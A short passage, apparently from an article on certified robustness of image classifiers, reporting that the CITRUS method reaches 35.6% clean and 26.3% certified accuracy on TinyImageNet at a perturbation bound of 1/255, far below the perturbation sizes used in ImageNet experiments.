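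Certification is also still limited to small problems. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 labels, CITRUS reached 35.6% clean and 26.3% certified accuracy with perturbations capped at 1/255. The universal perturbations in most ImageNet experiments are ten times as large.
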